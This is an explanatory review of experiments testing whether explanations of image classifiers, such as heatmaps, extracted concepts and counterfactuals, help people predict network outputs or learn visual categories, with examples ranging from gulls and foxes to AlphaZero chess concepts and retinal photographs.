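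The study's design left little room for explanations to improve anyone's accuracy, though Chiaburu and colleagues present them as effective. The network was right on eight of the ten images, so a participant who copied every prediction would score 80%. For the other two, the researchers deliberately chose mistakes where the explanation supported the wrong species. Explanations could therefore raise accuracy mainly by persuading people to follow the network more often.

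*Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) describes a test in which participants see no photographs and categorise 20 birds using only the words that an explanation system produces about them. They also report how much birdwatching they have done. The five species share some features, such as yellow plumage or black wings, but each also has a distinctive one, such as a red crest, so they are much easier to tell apart than the gulls. A similar test of XNN could show people the seven numbers for each gull without its photograph.

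## Do they help people foresee unusual or mistaken classifications?

In the gull experiment, people sorted photographs with the heatmaps in front of them, so they never had to anticipate what the network would do. In simulatability experiments, people have to predict the network's outputs for new images without explanations. In the main experiment of this kind, extracted concepts helped a lot when the network relied on an obvious but wrong cue, and a little when it classified leaves. They didn't help when people had to work out which foxes the network would confuse.

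### A score for usefulness

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and gave each person only one kind of explanation. Participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new ones. They did this three times, studying 15 images and making 21 predictions in total. They never saw the correct labels, because the task was to predict the classifier's output, whether it was right or wrong. They could look back at the images they had studied while making predictions, so they didn't have to rely on memory.

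The usefulness score is the average accuracy of people who studied the explanations divided by that of people who didn't. In one task, people who studied heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a common method, predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of outputs correctly in the three sessions. People without explanations predicted 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% correctly. The averages are 82.5% and 61.6%, so the usefulness score is 1.34.

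The highest possible score depends on how well people do unaided. If they are right 62% of the time, a perfect explanation would score about 1.6, but if they are right 75% of the time, it would score only 1.33. So a lower score on one task than on another doesn't always mean the explanation helped less.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The first task used the classifier that separated huskies from wolves by the background. Colin and colleagues chose the images so that the classifier misclassified about half of them. Someone who could identify the animals perfectly but ignored how the classifier worked would therefore predict its answers correctly only about half the time.

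In the leaf task, the classifier separated two plant families, Betulaceae (the birch family) and Celastraceae. Colin and colleagues picked families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape, so participants had to notice finer features such as the veins or the edge. This task comes closest to testing whether people might learn an expert's strategy from a network. But Colin and colleagues didn't balance the classifier's right and wrong outputs here, so participants could have scored well by learning about leaves instead of understanding the classifier.

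The third task used kit foxes and red foxes because ResNet50 often confuses them. As before, half of the images were ones the network had misclassified. Unlike the husky classifier, this network had no planted bias, so participants had to work out what was going wrong. Of the three tasks, this one best tests whether explanations help people foresee mistakes.

Fel and colleagues later ran the same three tasks with ACE and both versions of CRAFT's display. The table gives the usefulness scores, with average accuracy in brackets.

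| What people studied | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.00 (62%) | 1.00 (75%) | 1.00 (60%) |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 (59%) | 1.02 (77%) | 0.94 (56%) |
| Six heatmap methods | 1.06–1.34 (66–82%) | 1.05–1.13 (80–85%) | 0.90–1.00 (54–60%) |
| ACE | 1.15 (71%) | 1.05 (79%) | 0.78 (47%) |
| CRAFT, examples only | 1.38 (85%) | 1.12 (85%) | 0.88 (53%) |
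| CRAFT with heatmaps | 1.53 (94%) | 1.15 (86%) | 0.87 (52%) |

CRAFT was clearly the best method on the huskies. People who used it predicted nearly every output, including the mistakes, and beat the best heatmap group by 12 percentage points, probably because a row of snowy crops makes the rule easy to see.

On the leaves, CRAFT beat the best heatmap method by about one percentage point, or a fifth of an image per person. That difference is too small to show that concepts work better than heatmaps on this task. ACE did worse than most of the heatmap methods.

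Fel and colleagues call CRAFT's improvement on these two tasks significant but give no p-values. They also reused the earlier study's scores for the heatmaps and for the condition without explanations, rather than recruiting new groups. Colin and colleagues designed the test to allow this, and it lets researchers evaluate a new method with fewer participants. But a difference between the two sets of recruits could raise or lower all the concept scores. The new groups were also fairly small, with 22 to 32 people each.

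### Why did nothing help with the foxes?

No group given explanations did better on the foxes than the group without them. People who studied concepts did worse than that group, and those who studied ACE's concepts scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Fel and colleagues don't explain why, saying only that more work is needed.

Colin and colleagues suspected that heatmaps failed because they show which regions influence the classifier but not what in those regions influences it. To test this, they used an automatic measure to estimate how similar the regions that each heatmap method highlighted in the two classes would look to a person. Heatmaps were less useful when the regions were more similar, and the fox regions were highly similar with every method. But the comparison covers only three pairs of classes, which also differ in many other ways.

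CRAFT didn't help here, even though its main purpose is to show people what the network sees, so lacking that information is probably not the whole problem. The crops for the two foxes may have looked too similar. Fifteen images, about half of them mistakes, may also be too few for people to learn when a network goes wrong.

A third possibility is that people learned about foxes from the concepts, rather than about the network. The 52% score with CRAFT is consistent with this, since knowing the species gives the right prediction only half of the time. But people could also have scored 52% by guessing, and the published scores don't separate the photographs that the network classified correctly from those it got wrong.

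More faithful heatmaps weren't more useful either. Colin and colleagues compared each heatmap method's usefulness with its scores on deletion tests that remove pixels instead of concepts. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative, and some of the least useful methods had among the best deletion scores. The researchers didn't repeat this comparison for concepts, but the result is a good reason not to assume that CRAFT helps people just because its deletion curves are steep.

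### When a simple display did better

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked whether people can work out which properties of an image a network relies on. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. The animals differ in one pair of legs, which is closer to the middle of the body in Peekies and further out in Stretchies. In some pictures, the legs are in between, and the two names are equally likely.

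These ambiguous pictures encouraged the network to use other cues. Among them, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. In the clear pictures, Peekies tended to have cubic blocks and Stretchies round ones, but block shape gave no extra information when the legs were ambiguous. Background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to its name.

With generated pictures, researchers can change one property and leave everything else the same. Changing the legs reversed the network's answer in 41.7% of cases, the animal's colour in 7.1%, the block shape in 3.9% and the background in 2.6%. Shape pushed the logit in a fairly consistent direction, accounting for 31% of the variation in its changes, compared with under 1% for the background, although the two reversed the answer almost equally often. The right answer was therefore that legs, colour and shape are relevant, and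 background and posture are not.

Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people and showed each of them one of three displays, all for the same network:

- The simple display had 50 pictures in five columns, ordered by the network's logit from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.
- The counterfactual display showed how pictures would change if the network's output moved from one animal to the other.
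- The concept display had rows of example pictures with the regions belonging to each extracted concept highlighted.

The simple display contained no explanation beyond the network's outputs. Sixt and colleagues used the same number of pictures in all three displays so that nobody had more to look at. In a pilot-like first study with 50 people, only 49% of the participants included in the analysis noticed that colour mattered, so the simple display left room for improvement.

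Sixt and colleagues analysed 192 participants after excluding people whose written answers suggested they had seriously misunderstood the task. The table shows how many answered correctly for each property.

| Property | Right answer | Simple display | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | Relevant | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour of the animal | Relevant | 59% | 82% | 32% |
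| Shape of the blocks | Relevant | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Colour of the background | Irrelevant | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

People did far worse with concepts than with the simple display, and worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so the concepts misled them. About four in five concluded that the background mattered, and more than half concluded that the legs, the most important property, did not matter.

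The exclusions don't explain this result. Sixt and colleagues excluded 21 of the 80 people in the concept group and 9 of the 80 in the simple display group. If removing confused people made any difference, it should have helped the concept group.

Participants' comments suggest a problem with the highlighting. Many expected the system to highlight a relevant property completely and every time. One participant reasoned that if the legs mattered, the system would highlight only the legs and the nearby spine, but every picture had at least the whole animal highlighted. Another noticed that the animal was highlighted and the background was not, but couldn't tell whether the reason was colour, shape or rotation. These properties occupy the same pixels, so highlighting can't separate them. This explains the confusion about colour and shape, but not why so many people thought the background was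 relevant.

The counterfactuals changed the background very slightly along with the relevant properties, and a few people took this as evidence that the background mattered. Overall, the counterfactual group did not do significantly better than the group with the simple display.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The quality of the concepts is probably an important reason. Sixt and colleagues adapted ICE, Zhang and colleagues' NMF-based method. Because their network's activations could be negative, they dropped NMF's rule against negative entries, which is meant to make concepts easier to understand. They extracted ten concepts from a layer about halfway through the network and showed people the five that correlated most with the logit. Those correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34, so even the best concept accounted for about 12% of the variation in the logit. Such concepts might not help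 anyone predict the network's output, however clearly people saw them. CRAFT instead ranks concepts by their effect on the output, and the snow in the husky pictures nearly determined the answer.

The comparison groups also differ. In Fel and colleagues' experiment, everyone saw the classifier's outputs, and some people also saw concepts. In Sixt and colleagues' experiment, the concept display replaced the pictures arranged by output. Sixt and colleagues did not label the concepts as evidence for Peeky or Stretchy, because the correlations were so weak that labels might have confused people. The concept group therefore had less direct information about the output than the group with the simple display. The experiment shows that these concepts were a poor substitute for looking at outputs, but not whether they would have helped people who could see the outputs too.

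Fel and colleagues' task may have been easier because it used natural photographs. Snow is easy to name and is in a different part of the picture from the dog, whereas the colour and shape of a Peeky's blocks always appear together, as do many markings on a bird.

Participants also answered different questions. A person needs only one good rule to predict the husky classifier's output, but Sixt and colleagues' participants had to judge five properties separately, including some that the network hardly used. Someone could notice the legs, predict most of the network's answers, and still get the questions about colour and shape wrong.

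The results partly agree, since people did worse with CRAFT than without it on the foxes. A direct test would use the pictures of Peekies and Stretchies and show everyone the columns arranged by output. One group would also see CRAFT's concepts, and another would also see Sixt and colleagues' concepts. This would separate the effect of the concepts' quality from the effect of the amount of information on display.

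### Would a perfect heatmap be enough?

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested heatmaps on people with some machine learning experience. They trained one network to detect trains and buses, and another on bad labels, so that it detected cars, vans and trucks instead. In the first task, participants saw a photograph and chose which network was more likely to classify it correctly. In the second, they saw a photograph with a large blurred rectangle and judged whether the blur would change the first network's answer.

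Im and colleagues tested two real heatmap methods and an ideal heatmap designed to give away the answer. When participants chose between two networks, the difference between the networks' ideal heatmaps always indicated which one to pick. In the blur task, a scattered pattern meant that the network had detected no train or bus, in which case blurring the photograph was not expected to change its answer. Some participants saw heatmaps only while studying the training examples, and others also saw them during the test.

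| Heatmaps | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, training only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Ideal, training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, training and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, training and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Ideal, training and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without heatmaps was significant, so even the 12-point gain with SmoothGrad could be chance. But with only 43 participants in seven groups, the experiment was too small to rule out that heatmaps help by a useful amount.

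It is still surprising that people were right only 75.6% of the time with the ideal heatmap, since it showed them the answer. A display that reveals the answer helps only people who work out how to read it, so it is a little less likely that people in the gull experiment simply sorted the photographs by the numbers above XNN's heatmaps.

Explanations helped people describe the networks more accurately in only one comparison, though Im and colleagues report the benefit without this qualification. When choosing between networks, 41.7% of people with the ideal heatmap mentioned that one network mistook cars for trains or buses, compared with 16.7% without heatmaps and 12.5% with real ones. In the blur task, the important pattern was that blurring hardly ever changed the answer if the network had found no train or bus. 83.3% of people without heatmaps described this pattern, compared with 33.3%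 with the ideal heatmap and 12.5% with real ones.

The group without heatmaps had about six people, so 16.7% and 83.3% correspond to one person and five. Even so, the second result suggests that people who are busy interpreting the details of an explanation may overlook a simple pattern in the outputs, which could happen with concepts too. One participant with Grad-CAM, for example, thought the network responded to streaks of similar colour.

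### Explaining one class against another

Showing the concepts for each class separately may be the wrong way to explain why a network confuses two classes. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* describes a method for finding what separates them. Its main example contrasts two breeds of sled dog, the Alaskan malamute and the Siberian husky, using a ResNet50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input.

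The method first extracts six concepts for each breed separately. It takes photographs that the network assigns to the breed, gives more weight to activations that support that answer, and applies NMF. The crops for both breeds showed noses, eyes, ears and fur, and were almost impossible to tell apart. If the crops for kit foxes and red foxes were this similar, people could have learned little about the difference from CRAFT.

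The contrasting version trains a linear classifier to separate the activation vectors of the two breeds. For an activation vector x, it computes

z = w · x + b

where w and b are the classifier's weights and constant, and a positive z means that the vector is more typical of a malamute. It then replaces x with max(z, 0) · x, which removes everything on the husky side and gives the most weight to the clearest evidence for a malamute. NMF then splits what remains into six concepts.

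For example, suppose a patch of a dog's face has the activations (3, 0), a patch of grass has (0, 2), w is (0, 1) and b is −0.5. The face gets z = −0.5 and drops out. The grass gets z = 1.5, so its activations become (0, 3). The face may be much more important than the grass for recognising a malamute, but it doesn't help separate a malamute from a husky.

With the real network, three of the six malamute concepts showed dogs' feet on grass, grass alone, and the tops of human heads. Grass and people are irrelevant to whether a dog is a malamute, so the concepts suggested that the network was biased. To test the effect of people, the researchers pasted a picture of a person into 60 photographs that the network had classified as huskies.

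| Photographs | Average probability of husky | Average probability of malamute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| With a person | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| With a black patch instead | 0.342 | 0.189 |

Adding the cutout of a person raised the probability of a malamute and adding the black patch didn't, so covering part of the photograph can't explain the change. But the cutout came from a photograph the network had classified as a malamute, so something in the cutout other than the person might have contributed. The researchers didn't test the grass in this way.

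In a broader check with mixed results, the researchers moved activations from photographs of one class in the direction that should lead to another. The network changed its answer to the second class in about 80% of the pairs they tried, counting only cases where that class reached an average probability of at least 0.1. For an ordinary ResNet50, the figure was 34%. The direction that separates two classes can therefore be a poor guide to what would change the network's answer.

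The method also gave a plausible result on a problem that matters to specialists. Basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, looks much like trichoblastoma, another skin tumour. When the researchers contrasted the two, one of the concepts for the carcinoma was the outer layer of the skin. According to the medical literature, the carcinoma is sometimes attached to that layer, while trichoblastoma never is.

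The researchers did not test any of these explanations on people. The malamute result shows how extracted concepts can explain a particular confusion, but not whether someone who had seen the concepts would predict it. A useful next step would be to repeat the fox task with contrasting concepts. If people saw, for example, that the network associates one of the foxes with a certain kind of ground, they might do as well as they did with the huskies.

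*ConceptExplainer*, an interactive tool built on ACE, links similar concepts in different classes. For example, it shows that white wolves and Samoyeds, a breed of white dog, share a concept that looks like white fur. A person trying to foresee mistakes would probably need both shared concepts, which can suggest why a network confuses two classes, and contrasting concepts, which suggest why it chose one of them.

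### Choosing which examples people see

Extracted concepts can also help without being shown to people. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) uses them to choose the training examples each person needs. The person first labels some images, and the system estimates how much they rely on each of the network's concepts. Someone who separates objects by colour but ignores shape would get a high value for colour and a low one for shape.

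The system then uses this profile to estimate which images the person would classify differently from the network, and picks those as examples. For instance, Rong and colleagues simulated a user who mistook least auklets for crested auklets, two similar seabirds in CUB. Showing this user birds they already classify as the network does would waste time. Participants see the chosen images with the network's answers and ordinary heatmaps, so they never have to interpret a concept.

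In a 100-person experiment, participants predicted the network's outputs significantly better with this method than with an earlier one that chose the same examples for everyone. This suggests that extracted concepts can improve people's predictions, but the benefit comes from a better choice of examples, and the experiment doesn't show that people understood the concepts.

These experiments with people all date from 2023 or earlier, and none used current large vision models such as DINOv3. Gu and colleagues' 2026 test used DINOv3, but with an AI model in place of human participants.

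## Do people keep what they learned when the explanation is gone?

In the gull experiment, people sorted the birds with XNN's heatmaps on the screen, and nobody tested them afterwards without heatmaps. The husky and fox experiments hid the explanations during the test, but participants could still look back at the pictures they had studied. To measure retention, researchers have to remove both the explanations and the studied pictures and test people from memory.

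### Testing from memory

In the teaching phase, learners look at photographs and guess the species. Some are then told only the correct name, while others also get an explanation. In the test phase, everyone names new photographs without help. The photographs have to be new because people might otherwise remember that the bird on the pier was a Western Gull.

The group that gets only names is essential, because people learn from labelled photographs even without the concepts. Suppose novices name 25% of the gulls correctly before the lesson and 60% after studying photographs with extracted concepts. If people who studied the same photographs with only the names reach 55%, the concepts account for 5 of the 35 points gained. Comparing only the scores before and after the lesson would attribute all 35 points to the concepts.

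Both groups also need to study the same photographs, because people learn more from some than from others. They need about the same amount of time with them too, because a display with seven heatmaps takes longer to read, and people who use it also spend longer looking at the bird.

### Heatmaps as teaching aids

In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) ran this kind of experiment with heatmaps. They taught crowd workers to recognise five species of butterfly, three classes of eye scan (healthy retinas and two kinds of disease) or three Chinese characters. Each learner saw 20 teaching images with feedback, immediately followed by 20 new images without feedback. About 40 people took part in each condition.

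The heatmaps came from a small ResNet trained on the same categories. They showed which regions supported the correct class and flashed on and off over the image every half second. For the butterflies, they highlighted marks that naturalists use, such as the white spots on the Queen's wings.

| Choice of teaching images | Heatmaps | Butterflies | Eye scans | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 65.2% | 51.1% | 47.1% |
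| Random | Yes | 67.3% | 62.6% | 58.9% |
| STRICT algorithm | No | 65.0% | 64.6% | 51.9% |
| EXPLAIN algorithm | Yes | 68.3% | 72.4% | 46.4% |

With randomly chosen images, heatmaps raised scores by about 12 points for the eye scans and the characters but only 2 points for the butterflies. With 40 people per group and 20 test images each, luck alone would typically produce a difference of at least 2.4 points, so the butterfly gain could easily be chance. The 12-point gains are probably real, because even if individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, luck would typically produce a difference of only about 4.5 points.

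The butterfly task is the most similar of the three to the gulls, and learners seem to have made little progress in telling its look-alike species apart. Two of the five species are distinctive and account for about two fifths of the images. If people always got those right, a score of 65% means they recognised about 42% of the images of the three look-alikes, where guessing among the three would give 33%. With heatmaps, the figure would be about 46%. Mac Aodha and colleagues note that many learners still confused the similar species at the end, and suggest that longer lessons might help.

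The choice of teaching images mattered about as much as the heatmaps. For the eye scans, STRICT, an earlier algorithm that picks informative images, raised scores by nearly 14 points without any heatmaps. It treats a learner as someone who holds one rule at a time, keeps it while it works and switches to another when it fails, and it looks for images that will rule out the bad rules. EXPLAIN, Mac Aodha and colleagues' own algorithm, also favours typical images with heatmaps that are easy to read. It estimates how hard a heatmap is to read as

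difficulty = −(1/J) Σⱼ eⱼ log eⱼ

where eⱼ is the brightness of pixel j, from 0 to 1, and J is the number of pixels. A pixel that is fully bright or fully dark adds nothing to the sum, and one at half brightness adds 0.35, so a crisp heatmap counts as easier than a hazy one.

EXPLAIN did worst on the Chinese characters. It showed everyone the same sequence of images, and the fourth was so odd that nearly everyone got it wrong, which may have confused people for the rest of the lesson. Mac Aodha and colleagues then rebuilt the algorithm's measure of similarity from people's own groupings of the characters and rated the heatmaps by hand. EXPLAIN's score rose to 65.4%, compared with 53.1% for STRICT with the same groupings. The original measure, which came from the network, had evidently been a poor guide to what would confuse people.

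### Showing what separates two birds

A heatmap for one species may mark features that a similar species also has. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) instead looks for the difference between two photographs. Its VGG16 network, trained on CUB, turns each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of activation vectors. To explain why the network classified a bird as a crested auklet and not a red-faced cormorant, the method replaces one cell of the auklet's grid with a cell from a cormorant's. It tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 swaps and picks the one that raises the cormorant's probability the most. The viewer sees the two regions highlighted, in this case the beaks.

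Twenty-six graduate students in machine learning each did about six teaching sessions. In each session, they learned to tell apart two species, labelled "Alpha" and "Bravo" so that they couldn't use the names as clues. They classified nine training photographs with an example of each species in view, then five test photographs from memory. A session took just under four minutes on average, so the delay before the test was very short.

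After a wrong answer in training, some learners saw the counterfactual regions, some saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, and some were told only that they were wrong. There were only two options, so learners who knew they were wrong also knew the right answer, which makes the last group a matched comparison for the other two.

| Feedback after a mistake | Correct answers in the test |
|---|---|
| "Wrong" only | 71.1% |
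| Grad-CAM heatmap | 74.3% |
| Counterfactual regions | 78.8% |

The counterfactual regions raised scores by nearly 8 points, or about 0.4 of a photograph per session. Goyal and colleagues report that this difference is significant only at a confidence level of 87%, short of the usual 95%, and that the difference from Grad-CAM is significant only at 51%. If the true gain is 8 points, they would have needed at least three times as many sessions for a good chance of confirming it. In a follow-up with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, scores were also higher with explanations (72.4%) than without them (61.7%), but the sample was even smaller.

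The learners also saw few explanations. Someone who got six of the nine training photographs right would have seen only three.

The highlighted regions may have been confusing too. They marked the same body part in both birds only about 20% of the time, and in one example the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) proposed a method that matches the same parts in both images and tested it in a similar lesson with ten pairs of training photographs. One condition used explanations generated from random images. The paper concludes that people learn better when the regions show the same part.

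*SCOUT* (2020) adapted Goyal and colleagues' lesson so that learners could use only the highlighted regions. This makes it clearer where their knowledge came from, but it also removes information that an ordinary photograph would contain. *SCOUT* therefore provides less evidence about whether explanations add anything to a normal lesson.

None of these experiments used extracted concepts. Mac Aodha and colleagues' heatmaps mark the evidence for a whole class without dividing it into patterns. Counterfactual explanations highlight regions in one pair of photographs at a time, and nothing links the beak highlighted in one pair to the beak highlighted in the next. The results make it plausible that a network can help people learn visual categories and remember them for at least a few minutes.

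### Finding new chess ideas in AlphaZero

The most direct test of teaching with extracted concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that strong players might not know and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. Its network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations.

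A concept here is a direction v in the activations of one layer, as in most image methods. To find it, Schut and colleagues compare the continuation AlphaZero prefers with one it considered and rejected. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations at step t of the two continuations, they look for the v with the smallest sum of absolute entries such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

(In practice, the inequality needs a margin, because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it.) The concept is something that stays stronger throughout the plan AlphaZero chose, and nobody has to define it in advance.

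The researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, so it would score about 61% against the other. Ideas that separate two such strong versions are probably ones AlphaZero learned late in training.

This procedure produces many candidate concepts, some of which apply to only one position. The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. As the student, Schut and colleagues used an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

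The second filter is for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and found the main directions in which the activations varied for each. They then tried to rebuild the concept from each set of directions:

novelty = error with human games − error with AlphaZero's games

Suppose a concept is (0, 3, 4) and the activations for human games vary only in the first two units. The best reconstruction from human games is (0, 3, 0), with a squared error of 16. If AlphaZero's games vary in all three units, their error is 0 and the novelty is 16. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every number of directions used. This filter removed another 27.1%. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

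The novelty filter makes it less likely that the lesson merely repeats a textbook. A grandmaster may still know an idea with a high novelty score, because a player can understand a plan that hardly ever comes up in games between people.

### Teaching the grandmasters

The four players were all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The concepts had no names, and the players never learned which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

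| Player | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the players improved from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). (Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, apparently without accounting for the second set having one puzzle fewer.) Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

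In one puzzle, the player chose to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first uses the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king, then retreats it to that square. The weakness later lets White sacrifice the queen for a long-term advantage, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move. The player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The player described a related idea as "not natural".

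Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. If the player did learn the concept, they learned it from examples, without anyone putting it into words. That is encouraging for image concepts with no good name, but world champions are exceptionally good at finding patterns in chess positions, and a beginner looking at gulls has no comparable skill.

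The sample is tiny, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. Scores rose in eight cases, stayed the same in three and fell in two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, which implies a standard error of at least 0.32 across concepts. The gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the published figure. Results for the same player are also not independent.

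A bigger problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to other positions before taking the same final test. The players may simply have noticed that AlphaZero's answers tended to be strange and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, though they think experienced players are less prone to it because they routinely look for unusual ideas. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, since the researchers split the puzzles at random and each player saw only a few.

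Their own experiment with networks shows why the control matters. Student networks trained on a concept's positions got better at that concept, but they also improved on random positions, by more than students trained on random positions. The concept positions were therefore good teaching material in general, which could also explain part of a grandmaster's gain. A second group of strong players who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would show how much.

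### A difference that eye doctors could not see

The retina offers an unusual chance to test whether experts can learn something new from an image network, because clinicians knew of no clear difference between male and female retinas. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) describes a network trained on 84,743 photographs of the back of the eye. It correctly identified the patient's recorded sex 86.5% of the time in one test and 78.6% on 252 photographs from a separate clinic.

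Doctors could not see the answer in the photograph, but the researchers could score their responses against the patient's record, which contained it. This kind of study therefore avoids the difficulty of testing people on a distinction nobody knows.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained a VGG network on the same task. They used visualisations of what influenced the network to form hypotheses about how the retinas might differ, then taught 26 ophthalmologists to recognise the new features. Beforehand, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than a group of 31 non-experts. After the training they did much better, with an effect size of 2.63.

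The effect size is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A value of 2.63 is very large: if scores follow a bell curve, the average ophthalmologist's score after training would have beaten more than 99% of the scores from before training. But the effect size doesn't measure how often they were right. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, the gain would be about 13 points, such as from 50% to 63% correct.

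This is better evidence than the gull experiment that a network can lead specialists to a visual skill they lacked. However, the ophthalmologists learned features that the researchers, not an extraction method, had identified. The researchers studied the visualisations, turned them into hypotheses and taught the resulting features. This division of labour may be sensible, since the researchers could check a hypothesis before teaching it.

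The result also doesn't show how much the network contributed to the lesson. The non-experts were a comparison for the ophthalmologists' scores before training. Another group of ophthalmologists would have to study the same photographs labelled only "male" or "female" to isolate the value of the features. Nobody had trained the ophthalmologists on this distinction before, so they might have learned some of it from the labels alone.

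### Highlighting what an expert already teaches

Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues take the opposite approach in *HuTCH*, starting with concepts that an expert already uses in teaching. They wanted to help volunteers identify pollinators in photographs, and used two concepts, the hair on a bee's body and the narrow "pinch-waist" of a wasp. An expert marked a region with the concept and a region without it in 200 photographs of each insect. HuTCH uses these regions to find a direction for each concept, as TCAV does.

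The network first classifies the insect in a new photograph as a bee or a wasp. HuTCH then highlights the parts of the image whose activations point most strongly in the direction of the matching concept, which is hair for a bee and a pinch-waist for a wasp. This gives a clear lesson when the network is right, but if it mistakes a wasp for a bee, the learner sees the most hair-like part of the wasp highlighted as a reason to call it a bee.

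Mirhaji and colleagues compared the highlights with an expert's on 120 photographs, using Network Dissection's measure of overlap. The best version of HuTCH scored 0.31 and the best ordinary heatmap scored 0.21, so HuTCH's highlights were closer to the expert's but still far from matching them.

The HuTCH study tested no learners. Its claim that HuTCH makes explanations more teachable rests on HuTCH's agreement with the expert, which is a reasonable starting point but doesn't show that anyone learns more. Mac Aodha and colleagues' butterfly heatmaps also marked the right spots on the wings, but people who studied them did hardly any better. Researchers could test HuTCH by having half of a group of volunteers study photographs with its highlights while the other half studies the same photographs with only the words "bee" and "wasp". A week later, both halves would try to identify new insects.
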